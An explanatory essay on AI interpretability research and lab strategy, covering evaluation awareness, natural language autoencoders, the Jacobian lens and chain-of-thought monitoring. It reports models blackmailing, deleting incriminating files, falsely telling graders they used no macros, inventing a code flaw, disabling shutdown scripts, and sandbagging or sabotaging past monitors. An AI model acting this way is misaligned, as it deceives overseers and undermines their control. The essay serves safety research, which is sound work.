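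### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers first compared the finished model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer and looked for latents that were more active in the finished model. On the misalignment tests, these included latents labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text", whose activity hardly changed on ordinary documents. In the 100 invented situations, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing could not have caused the increase.

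They then chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE latents, four of them from this comparison. The researchers found the other six in less systematic ways, for example by checking which latents were active when the model mentioned a test. The last four directions came from pairs of prompts, by the same subtraction that Turner's team had used on GPT-2-XL:

fiction vector = activations after "The following is a fictional scenario." − activations after "The following is a real scenario."

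The researchers subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token, and ran the tests again.

| Test | Unsteered runs that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented situations | Over 80% | 0% | From 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
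| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first test, all 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but most either raised misbehaviour to only 1 to 5 percent or did not raise it. The figure of 8 or 9 percent is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the effect. If every direction had a true misbehaviour rate of 4 percent and the results were independent, at least one would reach 8 out of 100 about half the time.

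Both kinds of direction could change the model's behaviour. In one situation, the model normally refused to delete files that would incriminate it, but it deleted them when the researchers subtracted a vector made from prompts about testing and ordinary conversation. In longer tests, where another AI acted as the auditor, a latent for fake content and the fiction vector each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The researchers gave all the latents, but not the prompt vectors, the same length, so the results do not show which kind works better.

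### Ruling out side effects

To check whether any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave, Anthropic subtracted ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model mentioned testing somewhat less often but never misbehaved. Anthropic also used a classifier to remove garbled answers from the results.

These checks make general damage an unlikely explanation, but they do not exclude subtler damage. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves. Anthropic suggested that steering might have made it take every obvious action without weighing the ethics, or might have weakened its reasoning. A direction could also represent both evaluation awareness and ethical caution, in which case subtracting it would remove both. The prompt pairs do not mention right or wrong, which makes this less likely,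 but the researchers could not rule it out.

The misbehaviour was mostly going along with harmful instructions or temptations. In one test, the steered model trained a content filter on user data marked "do not use", while stating that this broke the rules. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own or trying to fool its testers, and suggested that recognising a test may just remind the model of its principles. No latents for deception or secrecy stood out in the comparison between versions, but this is weak evidence because SAEs miss many features. Anthropic called the experiments "far from airtight".

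It concluded that evaluation awareness explained part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models. Even with awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than an unsteered Sonnet 4. If Sonnet 4 also recognised some of the tests, this comparison understates the improvement. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, an outside news report, agreed that the results did not suggest a secretly misaligned model.

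The problem reduced Anthropic's confidence in its own tests. The company withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, according to a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card that the software developer Simon Willison quoted. Haiku often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected it to recognise the other tests without mentioning it.

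### Turning activations into text

An SAE latent needs a label, and labels can mislead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models at Anthropic to describe activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Each round of training works as follows:

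1. Run the original model on some text and record an activation h from one layer.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word. The verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the reconstructor only the description. It produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
4. Measure the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

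Suppose the verbaliser produces two descriptions of one activation. "A poem about to rhyme with rabbit" leads to an error of 0.3, and "a news report" leads to one of 0.9. Training makes descriptions like the first more likely, without labels showing which description is right.

The score doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are readable, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This kept the text readable, but it may also have trained the verbaliser to imitate what such thoughts are supposed to sound like. Further training raised the share of variance explained from 30–40 percent to 60–80 percent.

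Most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text, rather than in a private code shared by the two parts. When the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned drinking vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

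The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. This is the best evidence that NLAs can help with real problems, because the faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

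In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only where it gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

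The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying example. Anthropic had told the model not to use macros (small automated routines) in a training task, but it used one and added a line to its code claiming that it had not used any. Anyone reading the code could see that the claim was false, but only the descriptions, which referred to misleading a grader, indicated a motive.

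The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured anything that affects behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit did not name odd numbers as the answer, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

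### Measuring silent recognition of tests

To estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each. Another model judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives these rates:

| Material | Responses with signs of evaluation awareness |
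|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai, from users who had agreed to share data for training | Under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate exceeded 5 percent in ten of the 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model did not mention being tested.

These rates can overstate or understate how often the model recognised a test. A response counts if even one of its 50 descriptions matches, so a judge that wrongly matched one description in a thousand would flag about 5 percent of responses by mistake. In the blackmail test, the method found fewer cases than were evident from the model's own remarks, because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. For SWE-bench, some descriptions named the benchmark. Recognising a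 well-known set of coding problems is different from suspecting a safety test, and may not affect how a model behaves.

Researchers cannot directly observe whether the model recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed when it should. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate, and steering it away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to seem more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, although some differences were small enough to be chance. They recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

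A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether it was being tested. The researchers objected that the question might prompt the model to notice clues it had missed, and that a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledged that linear probes might also work. After the experience with SAEs, a comparison with linear probes seems important.

### Invented content and a test with a known answer

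NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model had read. Another named a source that did not appear in the passage, which was about Korean historical records. The descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

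Researchers can catch these errors by checking the original text, but they have no similar check for a claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer what another model would plausibly be planning and describe that instead of what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses and then testing them by other methods. Karvonen and colleagues also found that NLAs did not help another AI predict the behaviour of ordinary models, which is a further reason for caution.

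The researchers also tried NLAs on the model with a planted goal from the March 2025 auditing game. Without NLAs, AI auditors that had no access to the model's training data found the goal in less than 3 percent of attempts, even with SAEs. With NLAs they succeeded more often, but still in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts.

They also had some help, because the researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located the hidden concept. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned the model's odd habits but not the reason for them. Auditors of a new model would not know which layer to choose. NLAs also raised the success rate of auditors that could search all the training data. They gave no benefit when auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the documents used to plant the goal, as ordinary searching already worked well there.

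### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that does not require training a second model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which words a small change in an activation would make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. They averaged the answer over a thousand passages of text:

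J = average of (change in the final layer's activation ÷ change in this layer's activation)

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activation and W contains the weights that normally turn the final layer's activations into word scores. The full method, called the Jacobian lens, also rescales the result before applying W. Suppose an activation has two numbers. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 0.5 to the score for "fake" and 0.1 to the score for "lunch", and raising the second by 1 adds 0.2 and 0.4. For the activation (4, 1), "fake" scores 2.2 and "lunch" scores 0.8, so the lens lists "fake" first. The method uses an average because the result from a single passage would also depend on what the model was doing with the concept there.

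The title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the directions found by the lens play a similar role in the model's reasoning, but they take no position on whether language models have experiences. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe what happened when the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these directions while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model identified the passage as French, but it still wrote in Spanish when it continued the passage.

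The lens therefore shows information that the model uses flexibly, but it misses more automatic processing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that if a model had practised some kind of misbehaviour enough, it might do it without any sign in the lens. The basic method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

Researchers used the lens on Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail test. The model had access to a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation", the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

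This agrees with the 2025 result on the same model, though the two used directions found in different ways. All 180 runs came from six prompts, so the 7 percent rate may not apply to other situations. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

The lens also gave clues about puzzling behaviour in other models. Opus 4.5 ignored search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and reported made-up progress in the field. While it read the results, the lens listed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that it treated them as an attempt to manipulate it. Opus 4.6 failed to find a flaw in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" when it switched to this plan, and "fake" before it wrote anything about deception.

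It is easy to read too much into such words. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens listed words such as "secretly" and "trick", which almost never appeared for a normal model. But these words were already common after the model trained on documents about cheating, before it practised cheating on coding tasks. Either the documents had changed what the model was inclined to do, or the lens was picking up associations the model had learned from them.

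The researchers then changed what the lens showed. They took partly finished tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained the model only on answers that expressed ethical principles. Its behaviour improved on tasks without the question, and removing the new ethical directions undid most of the improvement. This comes close to the early hope of rewriting a system's goals, but the researchers made the change through ordinary training on text and used the lens to study the result.

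### Reading every conversation

NLAs are much too slow to monitor a deployed model, because a monitor has to cover every conversation, while an audit can concentrate on a few. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 2,000-token reply would take about a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered NLAs impractical for describing every token of transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and for monitoring a whole training run, but thought that linear probes or SAEs might be fast enough. A linear probe needs only 8,000 multiplications and a sum for an activation of 8,000 numbers.

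A low-compute monitor also has to predict bad behaviour, which a direction may not do even if it can steer the model. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether the four latents from its first comparison could identify the bad ones. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents did only slightly better than chance. Steering strongly with them could change the model's behaviour, but they explained little of why it normally behaved well in some cases and badly in others. A monitor that relied on them would miss many failures and raise many false alarms.

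### Checking a developer's own cases

Nearly all of these examples come from Anthropic, which built the models, chose what to investigate and decided what to publish. Suppose its researchers used a tool in 50 investigations and it gave a useful lead in five. A paper describing only those five would be accurate, but readers who didn't know about the other 45 would probably overestimate how often the tool helps.

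Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the July 2026 paper, expected the lens to be "useful (but limited)" in audits. He thought it would suggest explanations auditors had not considered, but also miss important things and raise many false alarms. He would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, and said the same of almost every other interpretability method.

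His commentary also describes an outside check, in which he reproduced the paper's central findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, and found that as few as ten short passages were enough to build a working lens. Anthropic has also released NLAs for several public models, along with the code to train more. Outsiders can use these to test the methods, but they would need access to Claude's activations to check what Anthropic reported about Claude.

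Anthropic published results that made its own product look less safe, which counts somewhat in their favour. The Sonnet 4.5 audit showed that a score of zero on Anthropic's tests overstated how well the model would behave. The audit could not establish how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the test situations were still invented and steering the model away from recognising them put it in an abnormal internal state. Anthropic accepted that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and that it also needed to observe the model acting normally in fully realistic ones.

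## What the laboratories decided, and the reasons they gave

A company's choice of research is also evidence. People who run a research team have usually seen failures that nobody published, so what they drop or keep can show outsiders something that isn't in the papers. But they must also consider deadlines, competitors and products, and they read the same papers as everyone else. When Google DeepMind's team gave up an aim partly because of the results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), its decision showed how seriously it took those results but was not itself a new result.

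### Anthropic's deadline

In his April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei set Anthropic a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He thought companies might have the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. But he estimated that his "MRI for AI" was five to ten years away, which meant 2030 at the earliest, possibly years after those systems arrived.

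He hoped to narrow the gap with more research and export controls on chips to China. The controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. He thought it was too early for governments to mandate scans, because nobody knew what such a law should require.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups in the field, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to do more. He also hoped to sell interpretability to industries that must explain their decisions. He was using the essay to recruit staff, attract customers and argue for a trade policy, so it is weaker evidence than what Anthropic did afterwards. Anthropic kept investing, and in 2026 it published natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. But even with natural language autoencoders, AI auditors without access to the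 training data found a planted goal in no more than 15 percent of attempts.

### Why Nanda stopped expecting reliability

Neel Nanda replied in May 2025, in a personal capacity, with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He was answering an argument he had once believed. It holds that people need interpretability to know whether an AI is aligned, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda at first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path, but later corrected this because Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim.

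Nanda objected that interpretability cannot meet the standard the argument sets for behavioural tests. Superposition and errors in researchers' tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that is hiding nothing. To show that a model contains no deceptive circuit, researchers would have to know they had not missed one, and he asked whether that meant understanding 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent. He suggested a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He did not expect any existing line of research to meet it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

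To get around the problem, a commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Others replied that published explanations fall far short of this even for the tiny parts of models they cover, and that a superintelligence might hide something in the part people thought they understood.

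Nanda recommended combining several imperfect methods that fail in different ways. If a behavioural test and a probe each miss 30 percent of deceptive models, and their misses are independent, only 9 percent go undetected. If both miss the same models, 30 percent still go undetected. A method that reads activations can therefore be useful even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, as long as it makes different mistakes. Nanda was also unsure how far his pessimism should extend, and said he could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover about interpretability before superintelligence arrived.

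In July Nanda gave a long interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The host, Wiblin, wrote that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". According to the podcast's summary, Nanda had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He also said in the interview that he had become "a big convert to probes".

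Nanda used ROME, the fact-editing method that Wentworth had criticised, to show how exciting results can mislead. Researchers can use ROME to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model will then give train directions to Rome. But if someone mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model may also answer "Rome". The edit seems to drown out the old fact instead of replacing it. This would be a serious problem for anyone trying to edit a model's goal, because the old goal might still be there.

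### Google DeepMind's change of aims

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. It would now choose problems by how much solving them might help AGI go well. A focused project works roughly like this:

1. Choose a long-term goal, which the team calls a North Star. One example is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them.
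2. Choose a proxy task on a current model, such as suppressing its awareness of a test. It is a good proxy only if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. Develop new ones only if these fail.
4. Keep checking whether the proxy still tracks the goal, and change it if it does not.

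The team also lets researchers explore without a task, but usually for only about two weeks at a time. They should then test their findings with a prediction that does not depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, finding a latent that seems to represent awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than showing that a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often the model attempts blackmail.

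The team's investigation of shutdown resistance shows how little work the method can require. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

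The team gave both encouraging and discouraging reasons for the change. Models had started to do things worth investigating, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in their scoring, and researchers had become better at planting hidden goals in models to practise on. But progress on complete explanations had disappointed the team. Larger SAEs captured concepts that smaller ones had missed, but their errors showed no sign of disappearing. Backup components made it hard to learn what a part does by removing it, and networks designed to be interpretable seemed unlikely to become efficient enough for leading models.

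Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, in which a model may write thousands of words of reasoning, use software tools and respond to the results. The model picks each token partly at random, which breaks the smooth chain of calculation that researchers follow to trace how one activation affects another. An explanation of one token may also reveal little about why the model made a decision a hundred steps later.

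The team's main example supports its method less well than the team suggests. The team wrote that the best way to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests was a steering vector from one pair of prompts. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said more strongly that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless in this case. But SAE latents had also changed the model's behaviour, and Anthropic's results did not show which of the two worked better.

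Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic had also started without a proxy task. They had wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not particularly helpful for reaching one. Nanda's team itself reported this disagreement, and attributed the success of Lindsey's approach to unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers do not have.

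In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team also said it could not rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time, and that it did not want everyone to stop doing it. Its members disagreed about how much research should follow curiosity, but accepted that such research might produce the most important discoveries. They found it hard to tell whether too many people were really attempting complete reverse-engineering. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up. They had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but felt better about their chances of helping AGI go well.

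The team also gave extra weight to the possibility of AGI within two to five years. Someone confident that AGI is much further away has less reason to hurry, though the team thought regular feedback would help long projects too.

The team had not abandoned SAEs entirely, and was interested in using them to find evidence that a model was scheming. On 22 December, three weeks after the essay, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its 2024 collection of SAEs.

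### Whether the field shrank

OpenAI's preferences show mainly in its research. Its interpretability team trained weight-sparse models in 2025, an ambitious project, while other OpenAI researchers used an SAE to investigate misaligned behaviour in GPT-4o. The company also invested heavily in monitoring models' written reasoning, which does not require interpreting activations. The three companies therefore disagreed about which work was most promising, but all of them continued interpretability research.

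The figures on staffing are rough. Wiblin wrote in 2025 that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that pragmatic work alone had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. The category is loose, since its list of names includes Amodei, a chief executive, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Neither figure covers the period after December 2025. There is even less evidence about funding. Amodei mentioned investments without giving amounts, and critics referred only to millions of dollars over many years.

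Public interest in ambitious work seems to have survived. On the forum where Nanda's team published its essay, readers gave 168 points to Leo Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability and 173 to *AlgZoo*, a collection of unexplained models, compared with 94 for the announcement of Gemma Scope 2. These votes reflect what readers liked and don't show what researchers did.

On this evidence, the claims made for interpretability became more modest, but the field probably did not shrink. This fits the podcast's summary of Nanda's view that interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research but still needed people.

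### Critics who wanted less interpretability

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had gone further in May 2025, arguing that trying to explain networks from their parts is a mistake. They compared neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a compression of at least a billion to one. They argued that if such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model.

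They added that a short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good objection to both the pragmatic and the ambitious approach. Nanda's team thought that networks have some clear structure that drives much of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and it was willing to ignore or limit these rules. If they cause a model's worst behaviour, an explanation of the clear structure will miss it.

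Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed results that had not lasted. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of sentences and a different one on another. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and wanted the field to get fewer resources.

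Their alternative was representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped to develop. But its steering vectors have proved unreliable too, and on AxBench they did much worse than prompting.

According to the website version of the essay, Google DeepMind had deprioritised its work on sparse autoencoders, which is accurate. Hendrycks and Hiscott overstated the decision in the newsletter edition, writing that the company had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

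When Nanda's team announced its new direction that December, Hendrycks thanked Nanda and added, "Most people pivot quietly." He said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah.

### A defence with one large concession

The linguist Christopher Potts answered the sceptics in August 2025 with *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a paper for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were organising on the field's next five years. Potts (2025) argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on cells. Hendrycks and Hiscott had used biology to argue the opposite, since nobody explains an animal by starting from subatomic particles. The two comparisons are compatible, because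 biologists understand many mechanisms in detail without being able to predict everything an organism will do. Nanda now hoped for something close to this in neural networks.

Potts rejected the claim that interpretability had never improved AI. He cited the discovery of induction heads, which had helped researchers design better versions of a rival to the transformer. He also cited the study of how transformers keep track of word order, which helped models handle much longer texts, though this counts as interpretability only under a broad definition. Both examples made AI more capable rather than safer, a side effect Olah had acknowledged in 2019.

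Potts conceded that he had no success story for interpretability in safety. He gave the example of a version of GPT-4o that had become extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knew, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without finding a circuit responsible for it. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he wrote, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. He advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

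Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 appeared the following month and is a better candidate for a success story. But Anthropic was auditing its own model and had no known answer to check its findings against, so the audit would only partly have answered his complaint.

### Whether pragmatism means giving up

Richard Ngo, who had defended basic research against Charbel-Raphaël Segerie in 2023, objected to how Nanda's team chose its problems. He thought that asking how research will be useful steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before developing them. He also wrote that, in AI safety more widely, "everyone sure seems to have given up" on solving alignment.

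He later clarified that he had mainly meant other work, such as model evaluations and demonstrations intended to alarm politicians, and that pragmatic interpretability was more principled. But he worried that it might become more like that work. A project to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested could help engineers fix the model, or it could only produce better evidence to show to company leaders.

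Rohin Shah replied that many people believe modest measures can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress happens this way. He thought that work such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of this in advance. Ngo wanted people to be able to tell beforehand that the research had worked, and he considered ambitious interpretability one of the few reliably beneficial areas of AI safety. Shah expected the combined effect of many partial measures to be good, even if some of them backfired. Their disagreement was about how to act under uncertainty, so better SAEs or probes would not settle it.

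Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. David Bau, whose group developed ROME, published a separate reply called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

The 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve a measured result. Methods that read activations take extra work but have to compete with methods that avoid it. The post warns that if projects continue only when they beat the baseline, work that teaches people something without improving a score will gradually disappear.

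The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into written descriptions. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, so the autoencoders do not explain a mechanism. They can also describe thoughts the model never had, so they may fail as safety tools.

Nanda's team had anticipated part of the post's criticism. It requires strict comparisons with baselines for new methods, but asks researchers who study how a model works only to make and test surprising predictions. Their projects can therefore succeed without beating a baseline. The post is also too harsh on natural language autoencoders, which led Anthropic to mistranslated training data that people could check. But its warning about incentives is reasonable, because a company or funder can compare two success rates much more easily than judge an insight.

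### Reading what models write

In 2025, the strongest competitor to interpretability was reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps that many recent models write out before they answer. Anyone who can see the text can look for signs of sabotage or deception, and a second AI can check far more of it than people could. This requires no SAE, probe or access to activations.

A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. In one experiment, researchers asked a model which of two chemical elements had the higher atomic number, then asked again with the order reversed. It sometimes gave inconsistent answers and supported each with plausible reasoning that never mentioned the order. Nanda told Wiblin that monitoring can work without perfectly faithful text, as long as a model cannot carry out something harmful without putting the important information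 in its reasoning. Leaving that information out should be hard on difficult tasks, because the model needs the text as working memory.

He also called the method "very fragile". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues had also called it fragile in a paper they co-wrote in mid-2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. A commenter on Nanda's May post, who worked on AI control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned), doubted that the method would last at all. The commenter expected the most dangerous models to reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read, so the commenter's team designed its methods assuming that nobody could monitor the reasoning.

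In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's safety documentation as calling this a "substantial decrease". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

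OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which people had instructed the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside innocent-looking text, and reported that the model broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. That last result is limited reassurance, because a model better at avoiding detection might also appear to break fewer rules. OpenAI said it had monitored the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

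Part of the concern was that OpenAI had used a looped transformer for part of Astra, as Kahn (2026) explained in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*. An ordinary transformer passes information through each layer once before it writes a token, while a looped transformer passes it through the same block of layers several times. If a block of ten layers runs four times, the model does 40 layers' worth of computation with the weights of ten, and none of the intermediate steps appear as text. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, so other companies have a strong reason to copy them.

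The design may not have caused the decline. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and said strengthening monitoring was a core goal of OpenAI's research. Several critics accepted that Astra's reasoning might still be readable, but feared rivals would take the technique further. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out what happened when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face that July.

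Interpretability becomes more valuable when written reasoning is missing or misleading, because the model's activations are still available. OpenAI wrote that the results showed the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. But much pragmatic work had come to depend on the chain of thought. Nanda's team had read it to explain the shutdown case, and listed reading it among the first methods to try. In a footnote to its December 2025 essay, the team wrote that detecting deception in models that reason in vectors rather than text was an extremely important problem, but that it knew too little about what such models would look like to study the problem productively.
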